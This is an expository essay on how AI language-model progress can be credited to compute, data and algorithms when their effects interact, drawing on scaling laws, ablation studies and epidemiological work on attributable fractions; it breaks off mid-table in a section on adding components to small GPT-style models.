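# Attributing AI progress to compute, data and algorithms when their effects interact

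## What is being divided when AI progress is credited to compute, data and algorithms?

Language models are programs that learn from examples to predict text. They have improved enormously since 2012. Over the same years, developers spent far more computation on training, used more and cleaner text, redesigned the networks and found better training procedures. Many researchers have tried to estimate how much each change contributed, and they usually report the results as shares of the progress due to compute, data and algorithms.

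Take a recurrent neural network from 2012, which processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, and set beside it Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The newer model predicts text far better. The two differ in at least these respects:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021, took more than 5 × 10²³.
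- Data is the text a model learns from, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 300 billion tokens, Llama 3 8B had 15 trillion. Quality matters as well as quantity: filtering out junk pages improves the data even though it shrinks the count.
- Architecture is the layout of the network's calculations. The big change was from the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to the transformer, which processes all the words of a passage in parallel.
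- The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) after each batch of text. Many developers moved from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter.

Compute, data and algorithms all changed as AI improved, and the value of each depended on the others, which statisticians call an interaction. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is due to each. Before calculating their shares, though, we need to specify what quantity is being divided.

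### Loss and the standard scaling law

Most of this literature measures performance by loss, a model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the correct token.

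Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers increase the size of a model, its data or its compute. Later work mostly starts from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

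L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

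The constants that Hoffmann's team published were somewhat inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82 (originally 1.69), A = 482 (406), B = 2085 (411), α = 0.35 (0.34) and β = 0.37 (0.28). The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a compute budget still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways.

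Compute enters through a second formula, C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan's team derived it by counting. Running a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice that. The total is 6N per token, and there are D tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists sizes and token counts for well-known models, from which the compute follows:

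| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

The approximation is rough. For Gopher, it gives a figure an eighth below the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs that Hoffmann and colleagues report. But it implies that compute and data are not separate ingredients, because doubling the training tokens without changing the model also doubles the compute.

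Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but used it on a smaller model and more text. With the refitted constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, and Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The second term in each sum is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Gopher has a small model penalty and a large data penalty, while Chinchilla's two penalties are nearly equal.

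The formula omits architecture and optimizer, so any improvement in them has to show up as a change in the constants or as a multiplier on N and D. It also assumes that the two penalties simply add, which makes the benefit of more data on the loss scale the same for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that couples N and D, and this law mostly predicts held-out runs better than the additive one. On one large set of runs, it reduced the error from 1.48 to 0.47 in extrapolation to bigger models and from 1.98 to 0.88 in extrapolation to more data, though the two laws did about equally well for the most distant runs.

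### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A drop of 0.03 in loss means little to most people and is hard to compare with a few points on an exam, so researchers often convert improvements into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. Researchers measure the performance of the old and new methods with the same training compute, C, then estimate the larger amount, C′, at which the old method would match the new one's performance at C. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

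In a made-up example, an old method reaches a loss of 2.60 on 10²¹ FLOP, and a new method reaches 2.45 on the same budget. If the old method would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 2.45, the new method's gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²² old-method FLOP. In a real case, the refitted formula implies that a model with about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion training tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss on half of Gopher's compute. Better balancing of parameters and tokens alone therefore gave a gain of 2 at that scale.

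The conversion is convenient, but it hides how the gain varies between tasks and scales. Davidson and colleagues point out that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and not much else. The gain can also vary with the amount of compute used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture-of-experts, an architecture that activates only part of the network for each token, using invented gains of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of this variation, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute and treats any single figure as one point on it. If the old method levels off before it reaches the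 target, there is no figure to report, because no amount of compute will close the gap.

In this literature, algorithmic progress means any change that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Many estimates include better data, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, uses the term "software progress" instead. It also points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as an awkward case. The small model looks remarkably efficient, partly because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the best model already trained, so it would be a mistake to multiply a frontier model's compute budget by that efficiency gain.

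### The choices behind every split

Anyone who divides up progress has to settle four things, and published studies settle them differently.

The first choice is where the history starts and ends. Architecture will look less important in a history that begins with GPT-2 in 2019 than in one that begins with the 2012 recurrent network, simply because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the later start leaves out the transformer's arrival.

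What is being divided also depends on the outcome scale, the units in which progress is counted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's internal measurements. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining (the long initial phase of learning from text), but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards successful answers. The progress to be attributed is therefore close to zero in pretraining loss but 22 points on the capability index. The choice of scale also matters within a single benchmark, though less. Some studies use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and on that scale a rise from 10% to 20% correct equals a rise from 50% to about 69%. In percentage points, the second rise is nearly twice the first.

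The list of factors also varies. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) divides progress among more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) divides it among compute, methods the whole field shares, methods particular to one developer, and whatever is particular to a single model. It has no separate factor for data, and instead counts tokens as part of compute and a developer's superior dataset as part of that developer's methods. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher can be credited to data, because Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as many tokens, or to algorithms, because the compute budget was the same and only the rule for splitting it between parameters and tokens had changed. Gundlach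 and colleagues count such a rule as an algorithm.

The last choice is the counterfactual, meaning what the world would look like without a factor. Suppose we measure the effect of Chinchilla's extra data by cutting its training tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. If the model stays at 70 billion parameters, compute falls too, and the refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.03. If compute stays fixed, the parameters have to rise to about 327 billion, and the predicted loss is 2.00. With the same formula and the same two models, the extra data lowers the predicted loss by 0.057 in the first case and 0.023 in the second.

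The counterfactual is less clear for architectures, because someone has to decide how well to train the old one. When Gundlach's team trained a small LSTM with the settings that a strong 2017 study recommended, it reached a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, it reached 5.9. "Without the transformer" could mean using an LSTM trained as people trained it at the time or one trained as well as anyone can today, and the transformer gets more credit in the first case.

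### Three questions that sound alike

Even with all four choices fixed, "how much is due to compute?" can be about the past, a cross-section of models or a hypothetical future.

For past progress, attribution means explaining the growth in performance between two dates by accounting for changes that actually happened.

The reasons models from around the same time differ from one another can be quite different from the reasons models have improved over time. If every developer in a given year uses a transformer, the transformer explains none of the differences between their models, however much it contributed to the progress since 2012. Mertens and colleagues get both kinds of answer from one regression on 809 models. Compute accounts for about a third of the variation in scores across the whole sample but for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and neither figure corrects the other because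 they measure different things.

For future progress, the question is what would happen if one factor stopped growing. Neither kind of accounting is enough to answer it. As Epoch AI notes, records of existing models don't include a GPT-4 trained with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Someone would have to run that experiment or assume a model of how the factors affect each other.

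How much AI progress would slow if compute stopped growing depends on whether algorithmic research needs more compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms grows threefold, which is close to published estimates. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and on a logarithmic scale compute gets 56% of the credit. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 44% of its former rate only if researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same pace without more compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes instead that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability, and if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would also fade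 toward zero.

Forecasts are sensitive to this. Whitfill's team forecasts AI agents' time horizon, which is the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. If OpenAI's compute spending follows the company's projections, with growth slowing after about 2028, agents reach one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend simply continues. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, predicts a smaller effect from a compute slowdown, because developers short of compute would put more into algorithms. The two papers differ on whether algorithmic research can substitute for compute or mostly depends on it, and percentage shares of past progress don't help determine which is right.

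The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the compute that companies devote to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway feedback loop of AI systems improving AI) by a year. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much algorithmic research would continue under the cap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, though less than other measures. They and Pachocki both note that it does not account for advances outside pretraining. For example, a limit set just below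 GPT-4o's pretraining loss would still have allowed nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3.

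## When does multiplication prevent a clean division?

Compute's 56% share in the earlier growth example depends on the assumption that each year's better algorithms triple effective compute for budgets of every size. The following small example compares a case where this is true with one where it isn't.

A developer starts with an effective compute of 1. Using 100 times more training compute with the old algorithm raises it to 100, and switching to a new algorithm as well raises it to 2,000. With the original amount of training compute, the new algorithm raises effective compute to 20 in case A and 2 in case B.

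| Effective compute | Old algorithm | New algorithm, case A | New algorithm, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training compute | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 times the training compute | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Both cases have the same start and end points. They differ only in how well the new algorithm does on a small budget, which a developer who adopted it after scaling up might never have checked.

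### Case A: the gains multiply

In case A, the new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 20 on either budget, and the total gain is 1,999 units. If the extra compute is added first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 100, which is 99 units, or 5% of the gain. If it is added last, it raises effective compute from 20 to 2,000, which is 1,980 units, or 99%. The increase is hundredfold both times, but it adds more units when it starts from 20.

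Logarithms remove the discrepancy because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithm of 2,000 is 3.30, which is the sum of 2.00 for the hundredfold increase in compute and 1.30 for the twentyfold gain from the algorithm. Compute's share is 2.00/3.30, or 60.6%, whichever factor is counted first.

If the effects purely multiply, the logarithm of effective compute can still be divided cleanly. Whether that is the right quantity to divide is open to dispute, and most people who ask about AI progress mean something else, such as how well the models perform.

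Suppose that loss equals effective compute to the power −0.1. In case A, loss starts at 1 and falls to 0.631 with compute alone, 0.741 with the algorithm alone and 0.468 with both. Compute gets 69% of the improvement if it comes first and 51% if it comes last. Adding a constant for the unpredictability of text would not change these shares, since it cancels out of every difference. Coming first greatly reduced compute's share in plain units, but it increases the share here because each improvement in loss leaves less for the next one to remove.

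Benchmark scores can make a clean division even harder. Suppose a model starts with 10% of answers correct, and the odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to effective compute. The score is then 92% with compute alone, 69% with the algorithm alone and 99.6% with both. In percentage points, compute gets 91% of the gain if it comes first and 34% if it comes last, mostly because there is little room above 92%. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list bounded scales with floors and ceilings among the cases where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on the scale. Compute's share of the gain in log-odds is again 60.6%.

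### Case B: the algorithm's multiplier depends on compute

In case B, the new algorithm doubles effective compute on the small budget and multiplies it by 20 on the large one. The larger budget multiplies effective compute by 100 with the old algorithm and by 1,000 with the new one. Even in logarithms, the split therefore depends on the order, and compute gets 60.6% of the gain if it is added first and 90.9% if it is added last. Davidson's mixture-of-experts illustration has the same structure.

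The general condition is short. Write y₀₀ for the starting outcome, y₁₀ for the outcome with compute alone, y₀₁ for the algorithm alone and y₁₁ for both, all on whatever scale is in use. Compute adds y₁₀ − y₀₀ if it comes first and y₁₁ − y₀₁ if it comes last. The two are equal only when

y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ = 0

The order matters unless the effects add on the chosen scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use the left-hand side as their measure of additive interaction. Dividing it by the total gain gives the difference between compute's two possible shares. This difference is 94 percentage points (1,881/1,999) for case A in plain units and 30 percentage points for case B in logarithms.

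Whether two factors interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors have an effect, the absence of interaction on the additive scale implies an interaction on the ratio scale, and vice versa. The direction of the interaction can also depend on the scale. In data they cite on lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects would give a combined risk of 1.5%, and multiplying them would give 5.8%. The actual risk was between the two, so an epidemiologist could report a positive interaction on the additive scale or a negative one on the ratio scale from the same data.

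### Shares that add up to more than 100%

It is sometimes possible to say how much each cause contributed to an effect. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Elliott Sober (1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer in classical physics because Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one. The forces add, and the gravitational force is the same whether or not the particle carries a charge. If gravity pulls with three units of force and electricity with one in the same direction, gravity is responsible for three quarters of the acceleration.

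Compute and algorithms do not combine like this in plain units. In case A, removing the extra compute lowers effective compute from 2,000 to 20, a loss of 99%. Removing the new algorithm instead lowers it to 100, a loss of 95%, so the two losses sum to 194%.

Epidemiologists have dealt with such sums for decades. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. As in case A, the effects multiply exactly. Among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) are attributable to smoking and 8 of every 12 (67%) to alcohol. These fractions sum to 142% because cases that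 needed both exposures count twice. On the simplest reading, there are 6 such cases, because the baseline rate plus the separate effects of alcohol and smoking (1 + 2 + 3) accounts for only 6 of the 12.

When effects multiply, subtracting one factor's share from 100% can understate how much the others explain. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, since one case can have several causes and the sum of attributable fractions "has no upper limit". Similarly, if compute explains 60% of AI progress, it doesn't follow that algorithms can explain at most 40%, unless the 60% comes from a scale on which the effects add.

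They also borrow an example from poultry farming. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will think the trait is genetic. Another farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will think it is caused by diet. Each has correctly explained the differences within their own flock, but not how much of the yellow is due to genes. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised the same difficulty about dividing the variance of a trait between heredity and environment.

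One response is to give interactions their own share. For esophageal cancer, the attributable fractions of five major risk factors sum to 115.8%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) reapportions the deaths by assuming that the risks multiply and that people's exposures are independent. About 42% go to single factors, 33% to combinations of them and 25% to everything else. Applying the same method to case A in plain units gives 5% to compute alone, 1% to the algorithm alone and 94% to the combination. The shares now sum to 100%, but nearly all the progress is not attributed to either factor individually.

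The shares for single factors are also easy to misread. Lee and Wu attribute 18.5% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to its interaction with smoking. Ending betel quid chewing would therefore prevent 45.6% of the deaths, more than twice the share for betel quid alone.

Another response is to add the factors one at a time in a fixed order. Mason and Tu (2008) divide the total among risk factors this way in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. This is reasonable if one factor leads to the next. But compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so there is no historical order to follow. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, is a further choice the analyst has to make.

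### Which interactions can a change of scale remove?

Case B is not additive in logarithms, but there are other scales to try. Raising effective compute to a power, and varying the power, produces a whole family of them. A power of 1 leaves the plain units as they are, powers very close to 0 behave like logarithms, and negative powers behave like loss. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) describes a similar family of measures that runs from the plain difference to the logarithm of the ratio. Compute's share in the example varies across the family as follows:

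| Scale | Case A: compute first | Case A: compute last | Case B: compute first | Case B: compute last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective compute | 5% | 99% | 5% | 99.95% |
| Its square root | 21% | 92% | 21% | 99% |
| Its logarithm | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 90.9% |
| Its power −0.1 | 69% | 51% | 69% | 87% |
| Its power −0.258 | 81% | 37% | 81% | 81% |

At a power of about −0.258, case B becomes additive and compute gets 81% in either order. So if loss fell as that power of effective compute, case B, but not case A, would have a clean division in terms of loss.

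Statisticians call an interaction removable if the effects add after some monotone change of scale, meaning one that keeps all outcomes in the same order. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) brought the idea to memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. In Loftus's example, people recall items after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of a correct answer drops more under one condition. The probability reflects the quality of the stored information, but nobody knows the curve that connects them, so the larger drop doesn't establish faster forgetting. Loftus draws four possible curves. Two preserve the difference in forgetting, one removes it and one reverses it.

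An interaction can appear on one scale and disappear on another even when no unknown psychology is involved. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km car trip. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up by the same amount from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14 minutes. The same problem affects regressions. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, simulates 1,000 observations in which two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. A regression on the logarithm finds no significant interaction, while a regression on the raw outcome does.

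Some interactions remain under every monotone change of scale. Suppose the new algorithm alone had given an effective compute of 0.5, making it worse than the old one on the small budget, but was still 20 times better on the large one. On any scale that preserves order, the algorithm's effect would be negative on the small budget and positive on the large one, so the two effects couldn't be equal. On a log scale, compute would get 60.6% of the gain if it were counted first and 109% if it were counted last, which would leave the algorithm with −9%.

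Reversals of this kind occur in medicine. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a large British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, users had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of non-users, but among women with an index of 30 or more, they had 0.67 times the risk. An average effect for all women would hide that the treatment was associated with higher risk in one group and lower risk in the other.

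An algorithm that makes no difference on the small budget but helps on the large one is an intermediate case. Strictly speaking, no monotone change of scale can make a zero effect equal to a positive one. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on evidence that the effect is exactly zero, and failing to detect an effect is not evidence of that. The same problem arises in small, noisy training runs where a new method seems to do nothing.

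Clear reversals may be rare. Among 66 significant interactions that a psychology journal published in 2008, Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four as nonremovable. But those interactions came from research on aging, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion among AI methods.

With more than two levels of each factor, a scale can fail even though nothing reverses. Loftus gives this invented table of success probabilities, for three levels of one factor (p, q, r) and three of another (a, b, c):

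| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every row and column rises steadily. Suppose that on some scale each outcome is the sum of a row effect and a column effect. Because rb (0.70) is greater than qc (0.65), r + b must be greater than q + c. Because qa (0.45) is greater than pb (0.35), q + a must be greater than p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But ra is 0.50 and pc is 0.55, so no such scale exists. If the rows were three generations of algorithm and the columns three compute budgets, an analyst who looked at only two of each could find a scale on which the effects add, but no scale would work for the full table.

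Finding a scale on which the effects add doesn't settle the shares either. In both case A and case B, the lowest outcome is the starting point, followed by the algorithm alone, compute alone and both together. If we score these outcomes 0, 1, 9 and 10, the effects add and compute gets 90%. If we score them 0, 4, 6 and 10, the effects also add, but compute gets 60%. Additivity in a table of four cells guarantees only that compute's share is more than half, because compute alone achieved more than the algorithm alone. Narrowing the share further requires a reason to prefer one scale over another. Berrington de González and Cox warn against getting additivity by using a scale that is hard to interpret. Their example is the cube root, which makes little sense unless the outcome is a volume. By the same reasoning, a power of −0.258 is no use for case B unless some quantity of interest varies in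 that way.

### Are logarithms the natural scale?

There are three good arguments for logarithms, and they establish different things.

If gains from compute and algorithms multiply at every budget and for every generation of algorithm, not just in four cells, then the logarithm is the only smooth scale on which all the effects add, apart from the choice of zero and unit. We can then no longer choose between scores of 1 and 9 and scores of 4 and 6. But this argument assumes that the gains multiply, which case B denies.

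*How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1985) shows that the logarithmic change is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric, additive and normed. Symmetric means that a rise and the fall that undoes it have the same size. Ordinary percentages are not symmetric, since going from 20 to 2,000 is a rise of 9,900% and going back is a fall of 99%. Additive means that successive changes sum to the total change. Normed means that the measure agrees with the ordinary percentage for very small changes.

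This is a strong reason to use logarithms for relative change, but a weaker reason to use them to divide credit. The additivity in the theorem is over successive steps, not over causes. Case B satisfies it too. With compute first, the steps contribute 60.6% and 39.4%, and with the algorithm first they contribute 9.1% and 90.9%. Both pairs sum to 100%, but compute's share differs between them.

The argument that seems strongest for actual history is that developers added compute and improved algorithms gradually over the same period. Suppose, in case A, that both grew in small steps at steady percentage rates, so that when compute had grown tenfold the algorithm's gain had reached about 4.5. Each small advance in effective compute then splits between the two in proportion to their growth rates, whether one measures the advance in plain units, loss or benchmark points. Summed over the whole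 period, compute gets 60.6% on every smooth scale. This gives the logarithmic share a meaning even for someone who cares only about loss, but it requires steady growth. If most of the compute had arrived before most of the algorithmic gains, compute's share in plain units would drop back toward 5%. Case B again needs more information, because the four cells don't show how the algorithm's multiplier changes at intermediate budgets.

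The case against logarithms is mostly about decisions. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. In one group the drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5%, a ratio of 2.5, and in the other from 4% to 9%, a ratio of 2.25. The 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second, even though the ratio favors giving them to the first. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, review the earlier argument that differences in risk are the right basis for a decision if its losses are proportional to the number of cases.

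A developer in case A could face a similar choice. Suppose there is enough extra compute to scale up one of two projects a hundredfold, and one project uses the old algorithm while the other uses the new one. In logarithms, both projects would gain the same amount. In units of effective compute, the project with the new algorithm would gain 1,980 and the other would gain 99. In loss, the project with the old algorithm would improve more, by 0.369 compared with 0.274. The logarithms describe the multipliers accurately, but they don't help the developer choose, because the better choice depends on whether the benefits follow effective compute, loss or something else.

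When the data don't show which scale to use, the purpose of the analysis sometimes determines the choice. Berrington de González and Cox discuss another study of asbestos and smoking, which estimated that smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. Multiplication would predict 221 and addition 31. The data were consistent with the sum but not the product, so the result could be described as independent effects on the additive scale or a negative interaction on the ratio scale. They say there is no way to tell which description better reflects the biology. But the researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That question depended on the absolute increase in risk from smoking, which was about the same with and without asbestos.

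The same reasoning suggests that 60.6% is a good measure of compute's share of the orders of magnitude gained in effective compute, if the gains really do multiply. It isn't necessarily compute's share of the fall in loss or the rise in usefulness, and in case B it is an incomplete answer even for effective compute.

Additive effects, on a logarithmic or any other scale, don't show that two causes work independently. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people, one of whom falls ill after either of two exposures and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects add exactly even though the second person's illness requires both. The same can happen with a benchmark. If either more compute or a better algorithm is enough to solve half the questions, and the other half need both, the score rises from 0% to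 50% with either change and to 100% with both. Compute is credited with half the gain whichever change is counted first, even though a developer who makes only one of the changes can't solve half the questions.

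## What do experiments that remove one component at a time measure?

Cases A and B came with all four outcomes filled in. For real AI systems, researchers have to train the missing combinations themselves, and they rarely train all of them. The usual shortcut is an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component and measures how much performance or efficiency falls. There are four main ways to run such experiments:

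- Remove one component from the final system, measure the damage, and put it back before removing the next.
- Add one component to the original system, measure the gain, and take it out before adding the next.
- Add the components in a fixed order, ideally the historical one, and leave each of them in place.
- Train every combination.

Applied to case B, they give these shares of the total gain:

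| Design | Compute (log scale) | Algorithm (log scale) | Sum (log scale) | Sum (plain units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one | 90.9% | 39.4% | 130% | 195% |
| Add one | 60.6% | 9.1% | 70% | 5% |
| Add in order, compute first | 60.6% | 39.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Add in order, algorithm first | 90.9% | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |

Removing a factor from the final system measures what it contributes when added last, and adding it to the original system measures what it contributes when added first. In case B, both factors contribute more when added last, so the removals sum to more than 100% of the total gain and the additions to less. With two factors, the two sums always average 100%, because when one factor is added first, the other is added last. If the removals sum to more than 100%, the factors therefore reinforce each other on the chosen scale, and if the removals sum to less, the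 factors overlap.

When components are added one at a time, their gains always add up to exactly 100% of the total improvement, whether or not the order matters. In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, the developers first improved the architecture, which lowered the training loss from 3.297 to 3.250. They then replaced the AdamW optimizer with NorMuon, which lowered it to 3.156, and changed how the parameters shrink during training, which lowered it to 3.125. NorMuon accounts for 55% of the total improvement, but its gain was measured on the new architecture and could be larger or smaller on the old one.

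Training every combination of components provides all of these figures, but researchers still have to choose which to report. The number of training runs also doubles with each added component, so ten components require 1,024 runs, compared with 11 under any of the other designs.

### Ablating a small transformer

Gundlach's team removed components from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For each version, they tried at least three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss every version could reach. That loss is still very high, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5%.

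| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each block to before it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | A simpler formula for normalization | 1.09 |
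| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | Under 1.05 |
| SGD to AdamW | Optimizer | 1.67 |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters toward zero. The gain from switching plain Adam to AdamW was negligible.

The team tested whether such gains multiply by building a "Retro Transformer", which reverts the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule all at once. The separate gains for these components multiply to 3.55, but the joint gain was only 1.33. In a second comparison, which starts from an LSTM, multiplying the gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. This is mostly the same discrepancy, because the 21.7 includes the 3.55, and the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the multiplied and the measured gain.

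Gundlach and colleagues' explanation for the "sub-multiplicative" gains implies that the components work better together, although the term might suggest that they get in each other's way. They compare the ablated model to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run far worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Removing one component takes away its benefit and also creates a mismatch, which reverting everything together avoids, so multiplying the effects of single removals overstates the combined gain. If the components had been able to cover for each other, single removals would have done little damage and the product of their effects would have been too small.

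If the figure of 1.33 is right, the mismatch must be severe. Moving normalization back to its old place reduces training efficiency by a factor of 1.87 by itself, while reverting all four components would reduce it by a factor of only 1.33. Reverting the other three after that would therefore have to make training about 1.4 times more efficient.

A footnote in the paper makes this less certain. The joint figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. The component gains come from single small models, so 2.7 seems the fairer number to compare with their product, 3.55. The product is then 31% too high rather than 167%. In logarithms, the removals sum to 128% of the joint gain rather than 444%. Using individual curves also reduces the implied gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer from about 6 to 2.2.

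Unequal tuning could explain some of the remaining difference. For the Retro Transformer's fitted curve, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs, compared with about three for each ablation, and a poorly tuned ablated model makes the missing component look more valuable. So there is fairly good evidence that the separate gains overstate the joint gain, but little evidence of how much. Adding the modern components to the Retro Transformer one at a time would be a good test of the Model T explanation. If the explanation is right, the product of those gains should be smaller than the joint gain.

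### Adding components instead of removing them

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues added components to two sizes of a small GPT-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Added to the baseline | Gain, 50M | Drop in loss, 50M | Gain, 110M | Drop in loss, 110M |
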